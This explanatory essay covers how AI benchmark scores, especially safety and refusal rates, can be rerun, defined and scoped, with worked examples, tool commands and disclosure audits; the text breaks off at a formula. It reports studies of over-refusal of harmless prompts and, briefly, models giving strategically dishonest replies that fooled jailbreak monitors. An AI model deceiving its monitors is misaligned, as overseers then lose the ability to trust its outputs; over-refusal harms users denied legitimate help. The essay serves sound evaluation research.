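# Reporting AI Benchmark Results Honestly Under Challenge: Rerunnable Tests, Stated Limits and Scope of Claims

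## What a benchmark score reports and how it can be challenged

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. An item can be an exam question, a programming task, or a request that the system should refuse. Most benchmarks produce a single score, often a percentage. Developers publish these scores in research papers, release announcements and system cards, the documents in which they report their tests of a model at release. Safety benchmarks measure something related to harm, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request.

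*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to DARPA, the American defence research agency. Because the AI research it funded kept falling short of its promises, the agency began in the late 1980s to set concrete problems, provide public data for building systems, and score the results on data the builders had not seen. People now also cite benchmarks to support conclusions about scientific progress or general ability that the tests' designers never had in mind. So someone who publishes a score and someone who disputes it may be arguing about different claims.

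### The parts of a score

Arithmetically, a score is an average. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error of a model f over n test items as

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its correct answer, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and ℓ is the rule that turns the two into a mark. With 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers. A test of refusals has no answer key in the ordinary sense, so somebody's judgement that a reply did or did not help takes its place.

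In an invented example, a developer sends its model 200 harmful prompts, finds that the model refused 188 of them, and announces that "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts". An outsider reruns the test and counts 178 refusals, or 89%. The developer's claim resembles real ones. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a 94% refusal rate on HarmBench, a test built from harmful requests, as an example of a claim that readers often cannot check, typically because the developer has withheld the prompts, the instructions to the raters, or the reason for its pass mark.

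The announcement makes a present-tense claim about harmful prompts in general, but the test covered 200 prompts on one occasion. The announcement also omits nearly everything that produced the count of 188.

| Part of the score | What the invented announcement leaves open |
|---|---|
| Items | Which 200 prompts, about which harms, in which languages, and who chose them |
| Model version | Which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the developer tested, and whether the public got the same one |
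| Provider | Whose servers ran the model, and in what configuration |
| Harness | What the software around the model did: how it sent the prompts, which tools it supplied, what it let the model remember |
| Safeguards | Whether the protections against misuse were on or off |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the developer allowed in the replies |
| Reasoning effort | How much work the model could do before it replied |
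| Attempts | Whether each prompt went in once or several times |
| Grader | Whether a person, a program or another AI model judged the replies, and what passed for a refusal |
| Aggregation rule | How the verdicts became one percentage |

Most of these entries come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers capability tests and sets refusal tests aside, but a refusal test involves the same choices. Some of them are easy to overlook. Two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Replies can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how a provider batches requests. The test setup is everything the tester fixes for a run, from the model version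 to the grader, and changing it can move a score a good deal.

The aggregation rule gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks like bookkeeping. *TxBench-PP* (2026), a benchmark of drug-research tasks for AI agents, states its rule unusually explicitly. Agents attempt each of 100 tasks three times, and each task's score is the average of the three attempts. An answer that the grading program cannot read counts as a failure. *TxBench-PP* calculates statistical uncertainty across tasks rather than attempts, since repeated attempts at one task are not independent samples.

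Such a rule can change the score even when the replies stay the same. In the invented example, suppose that the developer sent each of its 200 prompts three times, and that the model refused 170 of them all three times, 24 twice and 6 once. Averaging over all 600 replies gives 94%. Crediting a prompt only if the model refused every time gives 85%, crediting it for a majority of refusals gives 97%, and crediting it for any single refusal gives 100%. The Network suggests an average for typical performance and a worst-case statistic for risk assessment. For risk assessment, that favours the 85% here, because a person who wants the forbidden answer can ask again. Unreadable replies raise a similar problem. *TxBench-PP* can safely count them as failures, but in a refusal test a garbled reply harms nobody, and counting it as a refusal would let a faulty connection raise the safety score.

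In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object to the usual listing of results as a model, a benchmark and a score. They replace it with a path from a family of related benchmarks down to the subset of items and the scoring rule. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on one split of MATH-500, as found in one composite index. When they applied the scheme to public results, 96.5% of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun.

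A second score, like the outsider's 89%, is rare in practice. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their figures differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, so not all 94 cases are errors, but a gap like the one in the invented example would not be unusual.

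### Five kinds of challenge

The outsider in the invented example claims that the number cannot be reproduced. The developer should respond by comparing the two runs, prompt by prompt if possible, until somebody finds what differed. The totals alone are not enough for this. The developer recorded 12 failures to refuse and the outsider 22, so the results may differ on as few as 10 prompts or as many as 34, depending on how many failures the runs share. The outsider's figure is not automatically the correct one either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, separates what a benchmark's documentation describes from what its released code does. Where these conflicted or left something out, the auditors had to decide what to do themselves, and they present the result as a choice, not necessarily the one correct reading of the benchmark.

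A score can also be identical on every rerun and still be wrong, because the items or the grading are faulty. Freiesleben and Zezulka's example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition. Each photograph has one label, although by one estimate about 20% of them have several plausible ones. The ImageNet contest compensated by accepting an answer if the official label was among a model's five guesses. For a photograph labelled as a miniature schnauzer, a model therefore gets full marks if it guesses the right breed plus a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but none if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the picture shows a dog in a street and every guess is sensible. Fixing this kind of fault requires correcting the items and the verdicts, then recomputing the score.

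A comparison can be disputed even though both numbers may be sound. Suppose the developer in the invented example sets its 94% beside a rival's 90%. If the rival's model ran in different software, the ranking may reflect the software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. A publisher can respond by running both systems under the same setup, by showing that each had a fair setup, or by withdrawing the ranking and keeping its own score. Under the International Network's guidance, the grading should always be the same for every system, but the prompts and settings may differ if the purpose is to find the best each model can do.

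Other critics accept the count but deny that it means what the publisher says. A model that refused every request, including requests for help with chemistry homework, would score 100% on the invented test, but few people would call it a good model or even a careful one. The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. Run logs can't settle this. The publisher has to argue, with evidence, that what the test counts reflects that property, or choose a more modest name.

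The last challenge is that the result does not hold elsewhere. Benjamin Recht and colleagues, whose work Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, rebuilt ImageNet by imitating the original way of collecting pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, though their ranking stayed the same. The problem is worse for refusal scores, because real requests are often less blatant than those in a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both innocent and dangerous uses, which the company Scale AI built with a US government centre. Scale says that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most scenarios. A high refusal rate on openly harmful prompts would therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles such questions. The publisher of a score can respond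 to this challenge by testing further cases or narrowing the claim. The ImageNet evidence supports narrowing the claim, because it undermines the absolute scores as measures of general image recognition but does not undermine the rankings.

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the logic of a benchmark claim as M(F) ∧ A → I. A measurement M of some models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, and to challenge the inference is to dispute one of those assumptions. They borrow the test theorist Michael Kane's comparison of the steps from score to conclusion to the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the conclusion may fail too, however solid the others are. A response therefore helps little unless it addresses the assumption in dispute. For example, a developer that releases its code has not answered doubts about what the score means.

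### From a count to a judgement of safety

The same test may support both a descriptive claim, such as "The model refused 188 of these 200 prompts", and a normative one, such as "The model is safe enough to release". Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a rule for telling them apart in research papers. A claim is normative if it is used in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for deploying a model, to place the model above or below a danger threshold, or to declare the protections adequate. A bare figure that is not used in any of these ways is descriptive.

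The step from one to the other requires a view about how much failure is tolerable, which the count doesn't provide. In the invented example, 94% might be plenty if the 12 prompts the model complied with were requests for rude jokes, but it would be a disaster if they were requests for help with a nerve agent. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold can establish validity, and asks for a reasoned account of the evidence behind each consequential claim, including claims conveyed through interfaces and decisions as well as documents. This wider scope matters because the rule of Vishwarupe and colleagues applies to the text of a paper, and a developer can print "94%" on the day it releases a model, state no conclusion, and rely on readers to draw one.

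Safety benchmark scores deserve more scrutiny than most because people base decisions on them. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, companies use many of the claims in them to justify releases. Regulators also depend on such evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to perform evaluations to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Yet *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

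Vishwarupe and colleagues go further, describing an "evidential inversion" in which the more consequential a safety claim is, the less of its evidence outsiders can rerun. They propose graded disclosure as the remedy. Their ranking of claims by reproducibility is a judgement, though, and the public record complicates it. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting by the developer alone was much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for benchmarks of AI agents (15.1%). The two findings can both be true, because outsiders run the safety tests that are open to them, and the inversion concerns internal tests and expert exercises they cannot access.

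### Rerun, definition, scope

A published number should meet three main demands. Other people should be able to rerun the test, and the report should begin with what the number counts. The report should also name the cases over which the result holds, and *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) suggests declaring the task, language, class of model and date, along with a period of validity. A rerun is the most visible test of a number, but honest reporting requires more than making one possible. Reuel and colleagues point out that a reader may be unable to interpret a result even when every setting is on record. Three versions of the invented example show how independent the demands are.

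In one version, the developer releases its prompts, code, settings and model, and anyone who runs the test gets 188. The grader is a short program that looks for the words "I can't" at the start of a reply, so it passes a reply that begins with those words and then gives the recipe. The report mentions neither this flaw nor the fact that every prompt was a single message in English. As a result, hardly anyone can tell what the score counts or where it applies, even though they can reproduce it.

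Another developer begins its report by defining a refusal as a reply in which two chemists, working separately, found nothing that would help a person cause harm. Readers therefore know exactly what counted as a refusal in the 94% figure. But the developer keeps the prompts secret and doesn't explain how it picked them or what range of requests they represent.

A third developer states the scope of its result carefully. Its 94% refusal rate applies to single-message requests in English about household poisons, sent to the March checkpoint with all safeguards switched on, and the developer warns against extending it to longer conversations or later versions. But it does not publish the prompts or define what counts as a refusal. An outsider who wrote 200 new prompts of the same kind and got 89% could not tell whether the model had done worse or the two graders had defined refusal differently.

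## Publishing enough for a stranger to rerun the test

Someone who wants to repeat a published test usually starts from the publisher's description of it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a description is rarely enough. They make the fullest case for releasing the code as well, based on their three years of maintaining lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks on language models.

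### The case for releasing the code

Their argument starts from what they call the Key Problem. People can word the same correct answer in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the test is supposed to measure. Testers get around this by restricting the model to multiple choice, letting another model grade, or paying people to grade. Each workaround requires further decisions, such as how to lay out the options or how to find the answer in a long reply. So two people who run "the same" benchmark have often made different decisions, without either making a mistake.

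Prompt style and averaging method can change a benchmark result considerably. Biderman and colleagues ran five models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, using two common prompt styles. In the "cloze" style, the software checks the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer. In the other style, which comes from the exam-like benchmark MMLU, the prompt lists lettered options and the model picks a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the cloze style and 72.4% in the MMLU style, while Falcon-7B scored 40.2% and 25.9%. Mistral's lead was therefore about 10 points in the cloze style and 46.5 in the MMLU style. MMLU's official script averages over all questions, and averaging over its 57 subjects instead shifts the result by several points.

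Papers often leave out these details. Biderman and colleagues compare a benchmark's history to a game of telephone, in which each group rewrites the test for its own models and describes its method by citing an earlier paper, which may not have released its code either. They consider publishing the prompts necessary but not sufficient, and mainly recommend releasing the exact evaluation code. If a developer can't do so because the code is integrated with its internal systems, they ask for the prompts, the settings and the rules for extracting answers, with at least one complete account in the publication or linked from it.

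Developers need to attract customers and justify enormous investments, so their evaluations also serve as advertisements. A developer can choose a prompt style that favours its model and publish a number that is accurate but misleading. Releasing the code at least lets readers see that choice, though it also gives critics more to examine. Biderman and colleagues criticise the report on Meta's first Llama model and admit that it is easier to criticise because it disclosed more than most.

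The models in their comparison are old, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, has also measured large effects on newer tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, changing the harness moved the score by up to 11 points in one comparison and 15 in another. The provider made the biggest difference, with one open model scoring about 80% or under 40% depending on which company served it. Releasing the evaluation code would not have prevented that difference, because the same code can call either company.

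### One command, flag by flag

The command below runs HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, on Pythia-160M, a small open model. It extends an example from the documentation of the *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), or lm-eval, which the research group EleutherAI publishes.

```
lm_eval --model hf \
    --model_args pretrained=EleutherAI/pythia-160m,revision=step100000,dtype="float" \
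    --tasks hellaswag \
    --num_fewshot 5 \
    --seed 1234 \
    --device cuda:0 \
    --batch_size 8 \
    --output_path results \
    --log_samples
```

- `--model hf` loads the model through Hugging Face's software library. A faster alternative, vLLM, occasionally gives different output, so EleutherAI treats the Hugging Face version as the reference and supplies a script for checking one against the other.
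- `--model_args` names the model, the checkpoint and the numerical precision. Here `revision=step100000` selects a checkpoint from partway through training. If the publisher leaves it out, a stranger gets the default version on the day of the download.
- `--tasks` selects the benchmark. The command has no separate entry for the task's version, because the name `hellaswag` refers to whatever definition came with the installed copy of lm-eval. The publisher therefore has to report the version of the program (0.4.12, for example) and any change to the task's configuration file.
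- `--num_fewshot` sets the number of solved examples that precede each question.
- `--seed` fixes the program's own random choices, such as which solved examples it draws.
- `--device` and `--batch_size` set the processor and the number of items it handles at once. They look like housekeeping, but batching can affect a model's replies.
- `--output_path` and `--log_samples` save every answer and its mark, so that others can inspect them without running the model again.

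EleutherAI reorganised lm-eval's command line in December 2025, so a stranger should run `lm-eval run -h` to see which options the installed version accepts.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does a similar job. A comparable command for a hosted model looks like this, with a real provider and model in place of the placeholder:

```
inspect eval inspect_evals/hellaswag \
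    --model provider/model-version \
    --temperature 0 \
    --seed 1234 \
    --epochs 3 \
    --log-dir logs
```

With `--epochs 3`, Inspect sends every item three times, and it logs the run by default. Solved examples are part of the Inspect task definition, and some tasks let the user set the number of examples with a `-T` option. As with lm-eval, the installed version's help text (`inspect eval --help`) is the definitive reference for the flags.

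The two commands name the same benchmark but run slightly different tests. lm-eval compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible endings, while Inspect has the model reply with a letter. Many hosted models don't provide these probabilities, so outsiders often have to use the letter method. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which the two scoring methods disagreed on multiple-choice questions. "HellaSwag, 5 examples" would therefore be an incomplete report even if both sides used the same questions.

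### What to record besides the command

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) trace their study, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, to two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to cite. The reports had used different agent software. One had used the benchmark's official version, but its maintainers had since moved the version label, so the label no longer identified what had run.

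The table lists the details that a command like those above doesn't specify, and the record that supplies each one. It draws on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's record format and on guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Gap | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code | An update changes what a task name refers to | The commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code |
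| Container | A label such as "latest" comes to point to different software | The image digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents |
| Items | The publisher ran only part of the benchmark | The number of items and how the publisher chose them |
| Grader | New grading code or a new grading model changes the verdicts | The grader's version, its instructions and a log of its verdicts |
| Hosted model | The provider puts a new model behind an old name, or serves a degraded copy | The provider, the most exact model name available, the date of the run and the saved answers |
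| Remaining randomness | Replies vary even at temperature zero | The number of attempts per item and the result of each |

A container is a package that holds the operating system, libraries and files an agent uses during a test. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, publishes instructions for building one, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the digest, a hash that identifies the finished image, will differ from one build to the next. A stranger could start from the same image only if the publisher released it.

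Tests of hosted models are the hardest to make rerunnable. A run date lets readers consult the provider's list of changes, if the provider keeps one, but once the provider withdraws a model, readers can no longer rerun the test and the saved answers are the only evidence left. To detect degraded copies of a model, the Network suggests doing a small trial run and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This is a sensible way to catch a broken server but a poor way for an outsider to check the developer's claim, because adjusting a setup until it matches the published scores assumes that those scores are correct.

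Randomness is easier to handle, provided the publisher sent each item several times. If a model refuses prompt i with probability pᵢ, the number of refusals in one pass over the test has variance

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Prompts that the model always refuses, or never refuses, add nothing to this sum. In one version of the invented example, the developer sent each of its 200 prompts three times, and 30 of them got mixed replies. The standard estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) from three attempts is 1/3 for each of those 30, so the variance is about 10, and the count in a single pass typically differs from the average of 188 by about 3. The outsider's single pass gave 178. After allowing for the uncertainty in the developer's own average, the gap is about 2.7 standard deviations. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the two sides should look for a difference in their setups.

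The standard errors that lm-eval prints by default estimate how much the score would vary if the tester drew new questions from the same source, which helps in judging how general a result is. A stranger who reruns the same questions instead needs to know how much the score varies between runs, which can only be estimated from repeated attempts.

Few people will write all this down by hand for every run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore propose a manifest, a small file that the harness writes when a run ends, with fields for the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. They supply patches of about 30 lines each that add this feature to two open-source agent programs, and a script that checks manifests only for missing fields and wrong data types, so a temperature of 999 would pass. Leaderboard maintainers could ask for a manifest with every submission without coordinating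 with anyone else.

The evaluation cards of Reuel and colleagues apply at a later stage, where they put results from many existing sources into a common form. They work well with manifests, which record settings before anyone forgets them, because a card can only show that a setting is missing.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used five fields of this kind to score twelve well-known benchmark papers. Eight introduced benchmarks for agents, and four introduced older, static benchmarks in which the model answers questions or writes short programs. Each field scored 1 if the paper and its code repository disclosed it fully, 0.5 if partially and 0 if not at all. A paper's score is the unweighted average of its fields.

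| Field | Mean of 8 agent benchmarks | Mean of 4 static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported a container digest or the cost of running the models. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it counts failures by type in each of its environments. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, scored lowest, at 0.20 each. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and infer that automatic recording would help more than stricter peer review. That seems right, since reviewers can't recover a setting that nobody recorded.

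The averages are less precise than their two decimal places imply. One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, using only the abstract and the repository for two of them. Some scores are also hard to reconcile. SWE-bench got 0.5 for its model settings and AgentBench got 1, although both papers state the sampling method and number of attempts and omit the software that ran the open models. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, got full marks on cost for reporting training cost, but SWE-bench got zero because it reported only training cost. If MBPP had also received zero, the static average would be 0.59.

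The harness field raises the agent papers' average score, contrary to what Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. The agent papers average 0.44 on that field, which is higher than their overall average, and they would score 0.36 without it. The gap between the two groups comes from the other fields, mainly cost and benchmark identification.

The twelve audited papers also introduce benchmarks rather than announce developers' new scores, and some are years old. The much larger survey by Reuel and colleagues is better evidence about published scores in general, while the audit is more useful for its detail. A reader can dispute individual entries in the audit and still accept that none of the papers identified the software environment exactly.

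### What NIST and the international network ask for

Two official documents, both voluntary, now address these omissions. NIST released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's July 2026 guidance still linked to that draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October.

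In the draft, NIST advises evaluators to analyse their results statistically and state the uncertainty, share the details and data of the evaluation, and qualify their claims. It suggests they consider publishing results for individual items alongside the totals. It lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did during the test, as an emerging practice. The draft mainly concerns capabilities, but NIST says many of its practices also apply to other properties of a model's behaviour.

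In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had put 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs urge NIST to go further and have evaluators report how much results vary on each task. The researchers themselves run each task five times. Of two agents with the same average score, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different ones each time. An operator can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second. The researchers also want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging safety. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not reveal.

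The Network's guidance for third-party evaluators is more specific about records. They should note the model version, provider, commit hash and every setting, including the prompt templates. They should keep complete logs of the tested model and any model that graded it, and label each log as a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Reports should give the reasoning effort and statistical uncertainty, and mention any replies in which the model said it was being tested.

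Evaluators often try many prompts and settings before choosing the final ones. If they choose using the same items that produce the published score, the score will tend to be too high, and a stranger who reruns the chosen configuration will get the same inflated number. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. It also recommends keeping a record of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded.

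In the invented example, that split would leave only 40 to 60 of the 200 prompts for the final score, so a developer might reasonably prefer to write new prompts for tuning. Either way, the report should include how many configurations the developer tried before the published one.

Neither document clearly requires anyone to publish full logs. The Network tells evaluators to retain them, and NIST's language about transcripts is tentative. An evaluator could follow both documents and still leave a stranger unable to repeat the test, although a later auditor with access to the evaluator's files would find it much easier.

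### Cost and leaked items

Even when everything needed to rerun a large benchmark is published, doing so can be too expensive for outsiders. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, running an agent on all of SWE-bench (2,294 tasks), WebArena (812) or OSWorld (369) costs thousands of dollars per model. Biderman and colleagues add that the cost of testing hosted models falls hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible.

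A stranger who has the model's saved answers and the grader's instructions can check the marking without running the model again. For example, the research group METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and outsiders have reanalysed its data without repeating its tests. Such checks cannot show whether the model would behave the same way again, but rerunning part of the test can give some indication.

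Suppose that in the invented example the two setups produce different verdicts on 10 of the 200 prompts, the smallest number that fits the totals. An outsider who reran a random 40 prompts and compared each verdict would expect to find two of the differences, but would have about a one in ten chance of finding none. Rerunning only a fifth of the prompts would therefore give weak assurance. If the setups actually differed on 34 prompts, the outsider would almost certainly find some of the differences. This comparison is possible only if the developer has published its verdict on each prompt.

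Publishing a rerunnable test also takes work. Writing a correct version of even one standard test can take researchers a long time, and cleaning up internal code for release takes longer. Shared programs such as lm-eval and Inspect reduce this work considerably, and an automatic manifest takes almost no effort per run once somebody has set it up. The work involved is therefore a decent excuse for not releasing polished code, but a poor one for leaving out the model version or the date.

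The objection about leaked items is harder to answer. Published test questions can end up in training data, and later models may score higher because they have seen the answers. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made the same case to FedScoop for his company's chemistry benchmark, arguing that models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale has a commercial interest in private tests, but organizations that don't sell them share the concern. In a refusal test, a developer could train its model on the 200 published prompts, and the model might then refuse those prompts and few others.

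Keeping test items secret doesn't justify withholding everything else. A developer can still publish its harness, grader, settings and a few specimen prompts, and let an independent body run the hidden items. NIST has begun to offer a similar service. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that developers submit models and NIST tests them on data it withholds from them, using common scoring. The program starts with models that handle both images and text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it would not yet help with the invented refusal test.

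This arrangement keeps the items out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding bad questions. The publisher should therefore let at least one independent reviewer read the items. Prompts that are themselves dangerous need controlled access even if no one would train on them.

### Repeating a flawed test

Even a perfect rerun only repeats the test as its designers built it. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from EleutherAI, scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, in the cloze style. It scored 26.5%, about what guessing would produce, when it had to choose a lettered option. The researchers read the model's answers and concluded that it was failing to follow the format. Anyone who reran the lettered version would have got roughly 26.5% again. The researchers write that if the lettered style had been standard, they might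 have blamed the model's training data and spent a great deal of effort on the wrong problem.

Benchmarks for agents have more parts that can be wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits four such benchmarks, including MedAgentBench, where agents work with clinical records, and AgentDojo, which tests security. It covers 34 tools (functions that an agent can call, for instance to look something up or change a record). The auditors fixed each benchmark at one commit, as a careful publisher would, which ensures that everyone who runs the test gets the same defects. They included MedAgentBench and the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench because of known defects. The audit covered enough tools to estimate a defect rate only for AgentDojo, so it mostly shows that such faults exist, not how common they are.

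Faulty answer keys can also distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench made agents look overconfident, because an agent that solved a task and said so lost marks when the key was wrong. On a subset of tasks without the known errors, almost every agent predicted its own success more accurately. Rerunning the original tasks more times would have made the wrong result look better established.

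People found most of these faults because they could read the code, the items or the answers. Releasing enough for a rerun therefore makes a developer's mistakes easier to find. Somebody still has to look for them, though, and getting the same number in a rerun doesn't indicate that there are any to find.

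## Saying first what the score counts

A rerun can confirm a number without confirming the description that goes with it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's refusals) on three small open models. For one kind, they tried 50 harmful requests on each model, giving 150 cases. A program that searched for refusal phrases found a reply without any in 144 cases and counted these as successes, a rate of 96%. An AI grader, which judged how specific and convincing the replies were, counted 4 successes, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only restated the request.

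The 96% is the share of cases without a refusal phrase, and it is false to describe it as the share of requests on which the jailbreak obtained harmful help.

The main reason to put the definition before the number is that a reader who sees "96% attack success" first will probably assume the alarming meaning, and may never reach the appendix that corrects it. Deciding on the definition early also constrains the publisher. In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the model's 200 replies declined the request and then gave part of the information. A developer that hasn't yet decided whether these count as refusals can look at the results first, and has an incentive to decide that they do.

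Readers also can't tell from a test's name what its score counts, since two different benchmarks are called RefusalBench. In the *RefusalBench* by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), models are asked for help with protein design, and many of the prompts are legitimate research, so refusing is often a mistake. The other *RefusalBench* (2025) includes some unanswerable questions, which models should refuse.

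### The choices inside four safety rates

The table shows some of the decisions behind four common safety rates. Most of the options are defensible, so a reader can't infer which one a publisher chose.

| Rate | What counts as an event | Denominator | Who grades | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A plain no, an evasive reply, or a no followed by partial help | Harmful prompts, harmless prompts, or both | A phrase search, an AI model, or specialists | The average, or only prompts the model refuses every time |
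| Attack success | Any reply that isn't a refusal, some useful help, or a full answer | Requests, or individual attempts | The same options, plus a check that the help would work | The average, or at least one success per request |
| Deception | Any false statement, or only one that contradicts what the model had reason to believe | All conversations, or those with a motive to deceive | Someone who sees the model's written reasoning, or only its reply | Lies per statement, or conversations with at least one lie |
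| Hallucination | A wrong answer, an invented source, or any answer to an unanswerable question | All questions, or those the model tried to answer | An answer key, or a person or AI model that checks sources | The average, or questions with at least one error |

Classifying borderline replies differently can change a refusal rate substantially. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) examines 900 replies from jailbreak tests. Settling how to classify evasive replies and some other doubtful cases raised the share of replies that were not refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share that complied stayed at about 22%. The same replies could therefore support a "success rate" of 22%, 42% or 59%.

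A publisher may also have good reasons to score partial answers differently depending on the prompt. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses an error rate that counts partial refusals of harmless prompts as errors, but counts responses to harmful prompts as errors only when they fully comply. This rule is sensible because the paper's category of partial compliance covers only replies that withhold the dangerous part, but readers couldn't infer it from the combined percentage.

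A high refusal rate can be good or bad, depending on which prompts it counts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured refusals of harmless prompts separately from unsafe answers to harmful ones in 21 open models. On one test, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

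Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Across 53 models, those that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. The two studies used different models and tests, but they also counted different events. Al Hasan and Biswas don't count a safe, helpful answer to a hateful prompt as a failure, even though the model hasn't refused the prompt.

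The number of items behind a score can also shrink without anyone noticing. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, used Claude as a grader. Claude declined to score two of the six safety items, whichever model's answers it was reading. The software averaged the other four, and the original report did not mention this. The researchers now print the number of graded items beside each score and count the grader's refusals.

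A deception rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as deception, because a false statement isn't necessarily a lie. To count only lies, a tester needs evidence of what the model treated as true, such as its instructions or its written reasoning. The rate depends just as much on which conversations are included in the denominator. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 conversations, 100 of which give the model a reason to deceive, and the model lies only in 20 of those 100. The deception rate is 2% if the tester divides by all conversations, or 20% if the tester divides by those with a reason to deceive.

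Dishonest replies can also distort other safety rates. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues in which models gave strategically dishonest replies that fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. A grader that sees only the reply could therefore count an attack as successful when the model had given away nothing useful.

The 2025 version of RefusalBench avoids one ambiguity in measuring hallucination by reporting two rates with separate denominators. Its missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers anyway, and its false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the model declines. A single rate can hide the trade-off between these two errors. If a model declines 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the other 50 wrong, it hallucinates on 10% of the questions but in 20% of its answers. Training it to decline more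 often would lower the 10% figure even if its answers were no more accurate.

### How 1% becomes 63%

If each attempt at a request has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

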